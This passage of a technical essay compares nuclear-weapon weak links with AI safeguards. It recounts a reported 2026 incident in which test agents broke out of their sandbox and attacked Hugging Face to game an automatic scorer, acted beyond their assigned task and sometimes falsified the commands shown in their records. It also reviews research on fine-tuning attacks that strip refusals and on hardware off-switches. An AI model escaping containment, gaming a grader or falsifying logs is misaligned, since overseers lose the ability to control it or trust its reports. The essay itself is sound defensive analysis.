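The second requirement rules out pairing a weak link in the weights with a safeguard outside them. An operator can switch off a separate classifier without changing the weights, so doing this would not trigger the weak link. Fine-tuning is more promising as a shared stress because it changes the same weights that hold both the model's abilities and its trained refusals.

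Designers are usually advised to combine safeguards that fail independently of each other. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers whether AI safety techniques fail independently or together, and gives an example in which the chance that they all fail is one in 10 billion if the failures are independent. A safeguard and its weak link should not be independent in this way, because any stress that reaches the safeguard should also reach the weak link and break it first.

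Suppose fine-tuning on 200 examples removes a model's refusals. A weak link with a lower breaking point would have to destroy the dangerous ability well before the 200th example, say by the 100th. It would also have to destroy the ability before the refusals were gone for any set of examples someone might use, because a set that removed the refusals after 50 would leave the ability working. The chance that the refusals fail first corresponds to the probability of loss of assured safety in a nuclear weapon.

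Even in a weapon, a weak link's failure is not completely irreversible. A melted capacitor will stay broken throughout a fire, but a technician could replace it later. A model's weak link would have to be harder to restore than that, because people retrain models deliberately and often cheaply.

### One ability or the whole system

A weak link in a nuclear weapon has to disable only one function, detonation. An AI model may write letters, translate contracts and find flaws in software, so its designers have to decide how much of this a weak link should disable.

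Disabling the whole model is easier to specify and test, since a model that produces only nonsense is plainly harmless. But a false trip would be disruptive. A capacitor that fails without cause disables one weapon, while a flaw that disables one copy of a model could disable every identical copy, and thousands of customers may be using them.

Disabling a single ability would do less harm if it happened by mistake, but a single ability is much harder to define, because dangerous and useful skills overlap. An engineer who repairs a flaw in a program and an intruder who exploits it both have to find it first. A weak link that disables one ability also leaves all the others in place, much as a weapon's explosive can still burn after its capacitor has melted.

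If nobody has a legitimate use for a dangerous ability, its developer should try to leave it out of the model. That would resemble keeping the nuclear capsule in another building. A weak link is worth adding only when someone needs to use the ability in normal conditions. The developer then faces the same conflict between "always" and "never" that weapon designers faced.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

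In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The test used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well OpenAI's models could attack software. OpenAI described the events in a technical report that August.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and read many of the agents' own records. But OpenAI supplied the data and could redact confidential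 information, and the investigators' remit did not include checking OpenAI's own report.

Both accounts describe models that were working well. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and METR explains that some were impossible because they required the agent to exploit a flaw that was not exploitable. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. It also describes agents that recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway.

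A weak link would have helped only if some stress had reached it. There are four candidates in the two accounts.

- OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous work on computer security. A weak link tied to those classifiers would have prevented the intrusion by disabling the models at the start. It would also have prevented the test, which was meant to measure what the models could do without the classifiers. For these models, running without them was a normal environment.
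- Training had made the behaviour more common. Agents sometimes earned rewards after probing computers outside their task, and OpenAI found that such probing increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. But this was the developer's own training. A weak link that responded to it would have had to tell it apart from all the other training that made the model useful.
- Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. OpenAI had given some of them far larger allowances than its customers get. A fixed limit needs no detector and might have kept many agents off the board, but it would also have cut short honest work on hard problems. The next run would have started at full ability.
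- The agents defeated the barriers around the test. They did this by exploiting flaws in a service that supplied software packages, which damaged nothing in the models. Nor did the weights have to leave OpenAI's computers, because the agents could act on other companies' systems over the internet.

So any stress that tripped a weak link would probably also have stopped work that OpenAI wanted done. This case was more like a mistaken order than a fire. After a mistaken order, the weapon receives its proper signal, and nothing has happened to trip a weak link.

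### Why refusal training and monitored shutdown do not qualify

Training a model to decline dangerous requests is, in Sandia's terms, an attempt at a strong link. If someone gets past the refusals by fine-tuning or clever wording, the ability behind them still works, which is the same fault the old ready/safe switches had.

Written instructions to a model have this limitation too. In preliminary experiments after the intrusion, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in a commercial coding product could reduce the models' tendency to break into computers outside their task to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. The models are still able to break in, however, and the old behaviour returns if anyone removes the instructions.

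Monitored shutdown fails for a different reason. It can disable a model completely, but only after a monitor detects the danger and a person or program decides to act. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, found that agents were using the package service as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July after another alert, then blocked the routes the agents had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the company's own account as a failure to notice or act on several warnings.

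Better monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI says its current system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Staff who receive a severe alert now have 30 minutes to confirm that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if staff do not respond.

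The automatic stop would bring the system somewhat closer to incapacity, because the agents would no longer keep running if the engineer slept through an alert. But it would start only after an alert. If the monitor missed the activity or had stopped working, it would not page anyone, and the agents would keep running.

Agents may also interfere with the records that a monitor depends on. METR found small-scale falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, in which an agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These accounts are hard to reconcile from the published details, and a safety claim for the shutdown would depend on which is right. The capacitor in a nuclear weapon does not depend on accurate records, because the heat of the fire melts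 it directly.

### Software has no melting point

Software has no property like the temperature at which a capacitor melts. A computer runs a safe program and a dangerous one equally well, and misuse doesn't wear out either one. Nobody can yet identify a property of a model's weights that guarantees which ability will fail first.

A weak link needs a dependable threshold, but the threshold does not have to involve heat. Encryption can provide one, because an encrypted file of weights is useless without its key, for mathematical reasons that hold whatever happens to the building. But the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encryption protects a stored copy better than a running one. Designers could also give the chips that run the model parts that fail physically, as the weak links in a nuclear weapon do.

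Inside the weights, engineers can only measure how much retraining it takes to destroy an ability. This is more like burning complete weapons than melting samples of an alloy, because each test describes one model under one kind of retraining. OpenAI also warns that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough. Several unrelated changes over days or weeks can open an unintended gap, whereas a software update doesn't change a melting point. The objection therefore largely stands for weights alone.

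### Copies and second attempts

*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) argues that a single kill switch is not enough for a hypothetical system far more capable than people if copies of it can run on other devices. Today's developers can lose track of copies even when the system hasn't tried to escape. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the research models behind the intrusion and locked away their weights. On 29 July it found and shut down another saved version from the same family, which was still receiving a little traffic.

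A weak link in the weights has an advantage over a kill switch because every copy of the model includes it, even a stolen one. Each weapon has its own capacitor for the same reason.

Copying still undermines irreversibility. If an attempt to remove the refusals destroys the dangerous ability, an attacker can delete the ruined copy and start again from the original. When each attempt has a chance p of removing the refusals and leaving the ability intact, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

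1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Even if the chance per attempt were one in a million, the limit for a weapon in an accident, 10,000 attempts would give the attacker about a 1 per cent chance. These figures are probably too low, since an attacker can learn from each failure. Most strong links avoid the problem by locking after one wrong event. A file has no such lock, so the weak link in a model with public weights must either make every attempt very expensive or depend on something an attacker cannot copy.

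### An attacker chooses the stress

Assured safety, as Donnell describes it, covers even accidents that the designers never considered, but it depends on the stress reaching the weak link. It therefore can't be relied on against an attacker, who would keep adjusting the retraining until it broke the strong link while the weak link still worked, like a small flame aimed at the strong link. Weapon designers leave deliberate misuse to separate security measures.

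A weak link could be useful even if an attacker could defeat it, because models can also lose their safeguards by accident. A customer might fine-tune a model on harmless documents and weaken its refusals without noticing, or an engineer might load a damaged file. A weak link that worked only in such cases would still prevent some harm, provided that nobody advertised it as protection against theft. Against an attacker, its value would be the time and money needed to defeat it.

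Sandia can keep safety and security apart because a bomb doesn't try to get around its own strong links. The Hugging Face agents searched for flaws in the barriers around them and shared what they found. OpenAI now advises organizations to assume that models may attack the systems that control them. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* argues that if a system can modify itself, safety measures within its own operating code cannot be reliable. No agent in the July intrusion is known to have altered its own weights. If future agents could alter theirs, a weak link in the weights would have to withstand attacks from the agent it was meant to disable.

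### When people depend on the system

A weapon that becomes a dud in peacetime harms nobody. But if a hospital used an AI model to check prescriptions and a weak link suddenly disabled it, patients might suffer before the staff could arrange a replacement. The weak link could then cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, and an attacker could trip it on purpose.

Designers could reduce this danger by disabling only the dangerous ability, which a hospital is unlikely to need, or by keeping an older and less capable model ready to take over. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* describes fail-safes that are supposed to make systems fail gracefully in this way. The backup has to be independent of the main model, though, because whatever tripped the main model's weak link might otherwise trip the backup's too.

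The objection is weakest for models that no outsider uses. The research model that did most of the damage in July was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no customer lost a service when the company stopped all training and use of it on 25 July. Such prototypes may be the best place to try a weak link, since they are often very capable and run with fewer safeguards than commercial models. Operators of models that many people rely on every day would have good reason to ask for a higher breaking point.

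## Models trained to lose dangerous abilities when altered

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and change them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also run the model without the separate programs that would block dangerous requests, so the refusals trained into the weights are often the only safeguard left. These refusals are easy to remove. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning OpenAI's commercial model GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid its refusals.

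Since 2022, several groups have tried to train models so that harmful fine-tuning either fails or ruins the model. They do not compare their work with weapon safety, but a reader can treat their measurements as a race between a strong link, the model's refusals, and a weak link, its ability to give a useful answer. Retraining takes the place of fire. Assured safety is lost if some amount of retraining removes the refusals while the model can still give useful answers.

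The dose depends on the number of examples the attacker uses, the number of training steps, and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. To qualify as a weak link, the dangerous ability has to fail at a lower dose than the refusals, and further training must not bring it back.

### Early methods that block harmful training

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted a published model to be no more useful for a harmful task than one trained from scratch. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), rehearses the attack while the developer is still training the model. In each round, a program fine-tunes a temporary copy on the harmful task for K steps, then adjusts the original weights so that the copy would have done worse. In simplified form, it minimizes

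L_useful(θ) − (1/K) × Σₖ L_harmful(θₖ).

Here θ is the set of weights, θₖ is those weights after k steps of the rehearsed attack, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model does a task. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss on the useful task and raises the loss that would remain after an attacker's fine-tuning.

The experiment was small, and its model, BERT-tiny, is very small by current standards. The useful task was to identify a person's profession from a short biography, and the blocked task was to identify the person's gender after the researchers made all the pronouns neutral. Simulated attackers each ran 50 trials to find the best settings, with up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the protected model learned the blocked task hardly better than a network with random weights. The protective training needed to rehearse only 16 steps of an attack to achieve this.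 An older method, which removed gender information without rehearsing an attack, had no visible effect.

Despite its name, the self-destructing model keeps its useful ability throughout and gives an attacker no head start on the blocked task, so the experiment tested a stronger barrier rather than a weak link. Henderson and colleagues measured only whether an attacker would need more data, and left the question of computing power to later work. Their method requires the developer to know the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it.

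Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to modern language models under the name Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as refusals, and then trains against a range of rehearsed attacks, minimizing

λ₁ × (average of L_safety after each attack) + λ₂ × L_ordinary.

L_safety is high when an attack has worked, L_ordinary is high when the model has lost other abilities, and the two multipliers set the balance between them.

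The choice of L_safety mattered a great deal. When the researchers reversed the attacker's loss, as MLAC does, that loss rose sharply over the first few rehearsed steps and then fell, so a real attacker would only have had to keep training. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the model to stay as uncertain as possible about each next word throughout the attack. They reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, in tests with up to 26 different attacks. They assumed that no attacker would use a significant fraction of the computing that went into training the original model.

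Other researchers have found TAR much weaker. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier tests by Qi and colleagues showed that small changes in the set-up, even a different random seed, could overturn the original conclusions. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta. For each type of tampering, the researchers searched for the settings that produced the most harmful answers while lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. This limit makes their test a fairly direct measure of the race, because a run counts only if the ability has survived.

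On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the most effective tampering raised the TAR model's score to 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary version. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the ordinary version scored about 0.45. Eight percentage points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The training had weakened the model in normal use without making it fail when tampered with, like a capacitor that leaves the factory damaged and still does not fail in a fire.

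### Making harmful training ruin the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang's method, SEAM, comes much closer to a weak link. An attacker can still train the model on harmful examples, but SEAM makes each training step damage the model's general ability.

Training works by gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase that loss fastest, so each training step moves the weights the opposite way. Suppose g_h is the gradient for harmful examples and g_o is the gradient for ordinary ones. An attacker's step of size η changes the weights by −η × g_h, which changes the loss on ordinary tasks by approximately

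−η × (g_h · g_o).

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative and the change is positive. The attacker's step then makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM trains the model to have opposing gradients by minimizing

L = L_unlearn + α × L_refuse + β × L_trap.

The last term, L_trap, measures how closely the two gradients align, and is lowest when they point in opposite directions. L_unlearn makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model. L_refuse trains the model to decline harmful requests and also keeps L_unlearn from ruining the model. The developers used 4,000 harmful examples, 4,000 ordinary ones and 500 training steps.

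They then fine-tuned the protected model on 1,000 other harmful examples for 250 steps, increasing the learning rate to make the tampering stronger. The table shows average results from 20 runs on Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model. Harmfulness and ability are percentages, and ability is the average score on four standard tests. The top row gives the scores before tampering.

| Learning rate | Harmfulness, ordinary model | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, ordinary model | Ability, SEAM |
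|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 5.0 | 5.0 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

The ordinary model loses its refusals at the lowest doses and keeps nearly all its ability, which is the outcome a weak link should prevent. The SEAM model loses ability first. At a learning rate of 0.0001, its ability drops to about the level of guessing, and it answers every request with strings of words like "to" and "the". Its harmfulness score is then near zero because it cannot write a sentence. This makes it impossible to tell from the score whether the refusals survived, but that hardly matters for safety, just as the state of a strong link hardly matters once the weapon is a dud.

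The results at the middle doses are less clear. At 0.00005, the model has lost about a third of its margin over guessing but still refuses, so neither link has really failed.

The collapse comes from the trap, not just from harsh training. When Wang and colleagues made β a hundred times smaller, the same fine-tuning at 0.0001 succeeded as an attack, with a harmfulness of 67.5 and an ability of 47.3. Protected models need to be compared with ordinary ones because harsh training can ruin a model that has no protection. In *TamperBench*, when Hossain and colleagues chose settings for harmfulness alone, the MMLU-Pro score of an ordinary Qwen3-8B fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

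### Narrow escapes and false trips

SEAM lowered Llama-2's ability score by 0.8 points before any tampering. The study also tested four other models, with between 3 and 8 billion weights. The loss was the same on Qwen2.5-3B but larger on the other three, reaching 6.3 points on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, which fell from 61.5 to 55.2.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 and its ability exceeds 30. None of their main tests on Llama-2 exceeded both thresholds, but two of their 20 tests on the other four models did. The smaller Llama 3 model reached a harmfulness of 17.5 with an ability of 40.4, and the larger one reached 12.6 with 35.5. Ordinary versions reached a harmfulness of 77 or 78 at the same doses, so the attacker gained little. But an attacker can repeat whichever settings worked, so two in 20 is not a probability of loss of assured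 safety, as it might be for a fire.

Slower training also produced near-failures of the defence. With a learning rate of 0.000001, harmfulness on Llama-2 rose to 9.9 after 12,500 steps while ability was still 39.2, so a slightly lower cut-off would have counted this as a failure too. By 50,000 steps the model had collapsed. This trend is encouraging because a weak link should be more certain to fail in a longer fire, and here the longer attack did make the model collapse.

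A weak link must also survive normal use. After fine-tuning on harmless tasks, the SEAM model did about as well as the ordinary one. It scored 94.4 per cent against the ordinary model's 94.0 at judging the sentiment of sentences, and 17.3 against 18.8 on school mathematics. The developers also fine-tuned it on 2,000 harmless prompts that sounded sensitive, and its ability rose slightly. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, as might happen if a customer used a badly checked dataset, its ability score stayed at 50.8. Its harmfulness score rose only to 9.5, while the ordinary model's rose to 76.6. The SEAM model mostly kept refusing harmful requests, and the fine-tuning did not trigger the trap.

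### Whether the collapse is permanent

To test whether an attacker could repair a collapsed model, Wang and colleagues trained one for 50 passes through 10,000 examples. They tried ordinary examples, harmful ones and a mixture. The best result was an ability score of 25.8, half the original 51.6, although the repair attempt took 50 times as much computing as the attack. They suggest that full repair might take about as much computing as training a new model. The experiment shows that the damage persists through much more training than it took to cause, but it doesn't establish how much a full repair would need.

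This is good evidence that the ruined copy cannot be restored, but an attacker who kept the original file can start again with gentler settings.

Tampering can also avoid triggering the loss of abilities. SEAM gave almost no protection against one method that does not depend on harmful fine-tuning. The attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent on the ordinary model. Similarly, a failed capacitor cannot block energy that bypasses it. Adding 500 examples of more varied refusals cut the attack's success rate to 36 per cent by strengthening the barrier rather than the weak link.

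### When other researchers kept training

Two other methods, CTRAP and SDD, try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and trains the resulting model to give useless answers. According to *Antibody* (2026), further harmful training is then supposed to reduce answers even on harmless subjects to one repeated token. SDD trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that an attacker who tries to undo this also damages its ability to follow instructions. Wang, Zhu and Wang write that a 2026 method, Token Buncher, extends self-destruction to harmful reinforcement learning, in which an attacker rewards answers instead of supplying examples.

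In one of the developers' tests in *CTRAP* (2025), fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples raised an undefended model's harmfulness to 36.7 per cent but left the CTRAP model's at 1.6 per cent. *SDD* (2025) reports a "marked decline in general capability" after malicious fine-tuning, and this decline prevents harmful answers.

Zloczower and colleagues tested both methods with much more fine-tuning. They trained each model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, a total of 3,375 steps, and measured its harmfulness and ability at 21 points during training. They applied six protections to four models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

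The results were starkest on Llama-3.1-8B. At the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected one. On Zephyr, another open model, the harmfulness score with CTRAP rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while the ability score fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. The model lost its refusals but kept most of its ability, as if a weapon's strong link had been destroyed while its capacitor still worked.

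The largest loss of ability came under VAA, which trains refusals to survive small changes to the weights and was not designed to be self-destructive. The ability of Qwen3-8B fell from 0.455 to 0.255, but its harmfulness still peaked at 0.363 before ending at 0.241. VAA also gave the best protection in the study, on Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. Even before any attack, though, the protected Zephyr had an ability of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the unprotected version, so ordinary users would get a less capable model.

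Zloczower and colleagues attribute the pattern to the limits of rehearsal. Before publishing a model, a developer can rehearse only a short attack, or protect the weights only against small changes. The attacker then sees the published model and decides how long to train it. Enough training steps move the weights outside the region where the protection was designed to work. SEAM would face the same danger, since nothing forces its two gradients to stay opposed after many changes to the weights. The 50,000-step tests suggest that the gradients stayed opposed long enough to ruin Llama-2, but SEAM's own developers ran those tests. Neither Zloczower's group nor the *TamperBench* team tested SEAM.

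Each run used one random seed, and all runs used the same dataset. The researchers measured ability with 600 questions that they had also used to choose the settings for some of the protections. These limitations could change individual scores but are unlikely to explain a rise in all 72 runs.

Hossain and colleagues found similar results in *TamperBench*. They rebuilt SDD on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and average harmfulness after malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the unprotected model in both cases. They counted only runs in which the model lost little ability, so the promised collapse cannot have happened in those runs. The most effective tampering raised harmfulness above 0.74 in all 21 models in their main comparison, including five with added protection.

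The researchers also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent of the data harmful. Against this attack, tuning the settings of a method called Booster reduced the final harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the stronger version, harmfulness ended at 0.82 or above with every protection they tuned. Booster makes harmful training less effective and has no weak link, but it still has some use because a model could undergo this much harmful training by accident.

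### Leaving the knowledge out

All the methods so far start with a model that has already learned from a huge collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed the dangerous text before training began. They cite Jain and colleagues' explanation of why safeguards added later are so fragile. Fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over an ability without removing it, so a little more training on a related task can bring the ability back.

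Their filter searched for words associated with biological threats. The stronger version discarded every document that contained at least two of them, about 8.4 per cent of the main training collection. A weaker version passed some of the flagged documents to a small language model, which classified them by meaning and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

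The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training.

The method is closer to the early practice of keeping a bomb's nuclear capsule in another building than to weak and strong links, because it doesn't depend on one part failing before another. It has the same drawback as that practice, since a vaccine researcher with a good reason to ask about a dangerous virus gets no more help than anyone else. A developer also has to apply it before the main training and cannot add it to a finished model.

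Filtering is less complete a protection than a missing capsule, though. The largest retraining attack used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so a wide range of larger attacks remains untested. A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool, much as a crew could insert a capsule from elsewhere. Combining the filter with a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text helped against supplied information, but none of the protections in the study withstood retraining and supplied information together.

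Filtering also works better for knowledge than for skills. A developer can leave out papers on a particular virus, but would find it harder to filter out a skill that harmless work also requires, such as finding flaws in software.

### Comparing the failure doses

The table presents the results in terms of the race. The studies used different models, learning rates and measures of harm, so the doses are not directly comparable.

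| Method | When do the refusals or block fail? | Does the ability fail first? | Does retraining restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAC | Not within 1,000 steps, on one very small model | No, useful ability survives | No, the blocked task stays hard to learn at the tested doses |
| TAR | Developers report resistance for hundreds of steps, but Hossain and colleagues found settings that defeat it | No, much of the ability is gone before tampering | No collapse to reverse |
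| SEAM | In 2 of 20 tests on newer models, by the developers' own rule | Usually, in the developers' tests | Not in a ruined copy, at 50 times the computing of the attack |
| CTRAP | Within 3,375 steps, in tests by Zloczower and colleagues | No, most of it survives on Zephyr | Little to restore |
| SDD | Within 3,375 steps, in the same tests | Not in the runs that Hossain and colleagues counted | No collapse to reverse |
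| Filtering | No refusals involved | The knowledge is missing from the start | Not within 10,000 steps, though supplied text can replace it |

SEAM is the only method in the table with good evidence that the ability usually fails before the refusals do. All of that evidence comes from its developers, and the record of similar methods is a reason for caution. Hossain and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a model forget dangerous abilities withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

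A convincing independent test of SEAM would increase the dose gradually and record both scores at every stage, as Zloczower's group did for the other methods. Recording only the final scores could miss a dose at which the model was briefly both harmful and capable, and an attacker could stop there. The test would also need to measure the dangerous ability itself. General knowledge is a rough substitute, because a model might lose a third of its margin over guessing on school-style questions and still explain how to make a poison.

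Developers have begun to use some forms of tamper resistance in released models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss models as an example. OpenAI reported that versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability. This result is useful, but it does not show that tampering made the models lose an ability they already had. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that most technical reports from developers of leading open-weight models include no tampering tests, so outsiders cannot tell from them how much tampering would remove the models' refusals.

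## Chips and services that stop working without authorization

Someone who ruins a copy of a model's weights while tampering with it can start again from the original file. Chips are much harder to copy, and a large model needs many of them. Several researchers have therefore proposed chips that stop working when their authorization runs out or when someone breaks into their case.

### How an offline license would work

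An offline license is a signed permission to do a fixed amount of computing. The chip needs no internet connection because its owner can deliver the license as a file. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation and a separate group led by Onni Aarne proposed the idea in January 2024. Later that year, Petrie (2024) worked out a simple version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*.

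Each license names one chip and contains a serial number and a number of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. A regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The process has five steps:

1. When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for a license.
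2. It checks the signature, the chip's name and the serial number, which must be higher than that of any license it has already used.
3. If everything is in order, it records the serial number and adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. Without one, it does no more computing.

Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version, in which a chip with an expired license may continue to run at reduced capacity.

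The regulator stops a chip by issuing it no more licenses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block an order to stop. A thief can't keep a chip running by disconnecting it, because it then gets no new licenses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using this method as a "pause button" for AI development on chips that are already installed.

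### Why a license is mostly a lock

In Sandia's terms, a license check is closer to a strong link than to a weak link, because it requires a specific signal and a new license fully restores the chip. If someone defeats the check, for example by stopping the meter, the chip still works at full capability. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree, but that also requires a working circuit.

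A later design adds something more like a weak link. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across a chip. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as addition or routing data, and stops when its own allowance reaches zero. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To get more, the block generates a random number and needs a license with a valid signature for that number, so an old license won't work. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100.

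Petrie would put the security circuitry beside the essential circuitry, so that anyone who tries to cut out the security circuitry risks breaking the essential circuitry too. Weapon designers place a weak link beside its strong link for the same reason. The damage to the chip would be permanent, and no sensor would have to detect the tampering.

The number of blocks also helps the defender. Suppose an attacker can disable one block without damaging the chip 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance of doing this 10,000 times in a row is

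0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000, and each failure costs the attacker a chip. But at 99.99 per cent the chance rises to 37 per cent. The paper presents a design rather than a tested chip, so the real figure is unknown.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker must defeat each block separately. A stolen private key would satisfy all 10,000 blocks at once, so its theft would be a common-cause failure. Petrie recommends different keys for different batches of chips, and several types of block, including some that use no cryptography. The variety would protect against a broken algorithm, just as two dissimilar strong links protect against a shared flaw.

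### Enclosures that disable a chip when opened

Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors also want to protect chips from people who can take the hardware apart. Their proposal, flexHEG, seals an AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that enforces rules about what the chip may compute. Tampering with the enclosure would wipe the secret information on both processors. It could also blow many microscopic fuses on the AI chip, permanently disabling it. The design keeps this mechanism separate from the rest of the system so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

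The second part of their series, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), calls for almost the same order of failure as a weapon designer would. Tampering "should trigger permanent disablement of the accelerator before the guarantees can be disabled". The accelerator is the AI chip, and the guarantees are the rules.

In one version, a conductor winds through the wall of the enclosure, and a circuit measures the conductor's electrical properties. If a drill breaks the conductor, the reading changes and the circuit destroys the chip. It might discharge large capacitors into the chip, permanently connect thousands of tiny switches called antifuses, or ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface.

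These capacitors have to stay charged and discharge when triggered, whereas a weapon's capacitor protects people by failing. Brewer would call this active protection. A battery would keep the sensors running when someone cuts the power, and several independent sensors would avoid a single point of failure. But an attacker who disabled all the sensors first would still trigger no response.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a secret key from small variations in a physical object, such as a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall, and needs no battery. Breaking the wall alters the mesh, so the device can no longer derive the key. If the chip needs that key to unlock its firmware, the basic software that runs it, the damage disables the chip. Of the hardware proposals, this is the most similar to a nuclear weapon's weak link, such as a capacitor that melts in a fire.

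*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes two weaknesses. Deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to counter some attacks, so the enclosure might also need sensors that respond in about a millisecond. An attacker who obtained the unlocked firmware once, perhaps from a dishonest employee, could use it on every chip, so the key would no longer be essential.

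Enclosures also complicate cooling and repairs. A modern AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure must let out without leaving an opening for tools. Technicians cannot open the enclosure to make repairs. The same report says nation-states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though it cannot estimate the cost per device.

### Destroying the key to encrypted weights

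A less destructive response to tampering is to erase the key to a model's encrypted weights, which disables the model without damaging the chip. A false alarm would then do far less harm than one that destroyed the processor, because the developer could restore the key from a backup.

But the backup also makes the loss reversible. The weights are permanently lost only if nobody has another copy of the key or an unencrypted copy of the weights, and few developers would risk having no backup of an expensive model. In practice, destroying the key would permanently lock out a thief but not the developer, which may be enough.

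Petrie and colleagues suggest that weights should leave a flexHEG device only when encrypted so that only specific other devices could unlock them. A stolen file would then be useless. The tamper response would also have to clear the chip's working memory, which holds the decrypted weights while the model runs.

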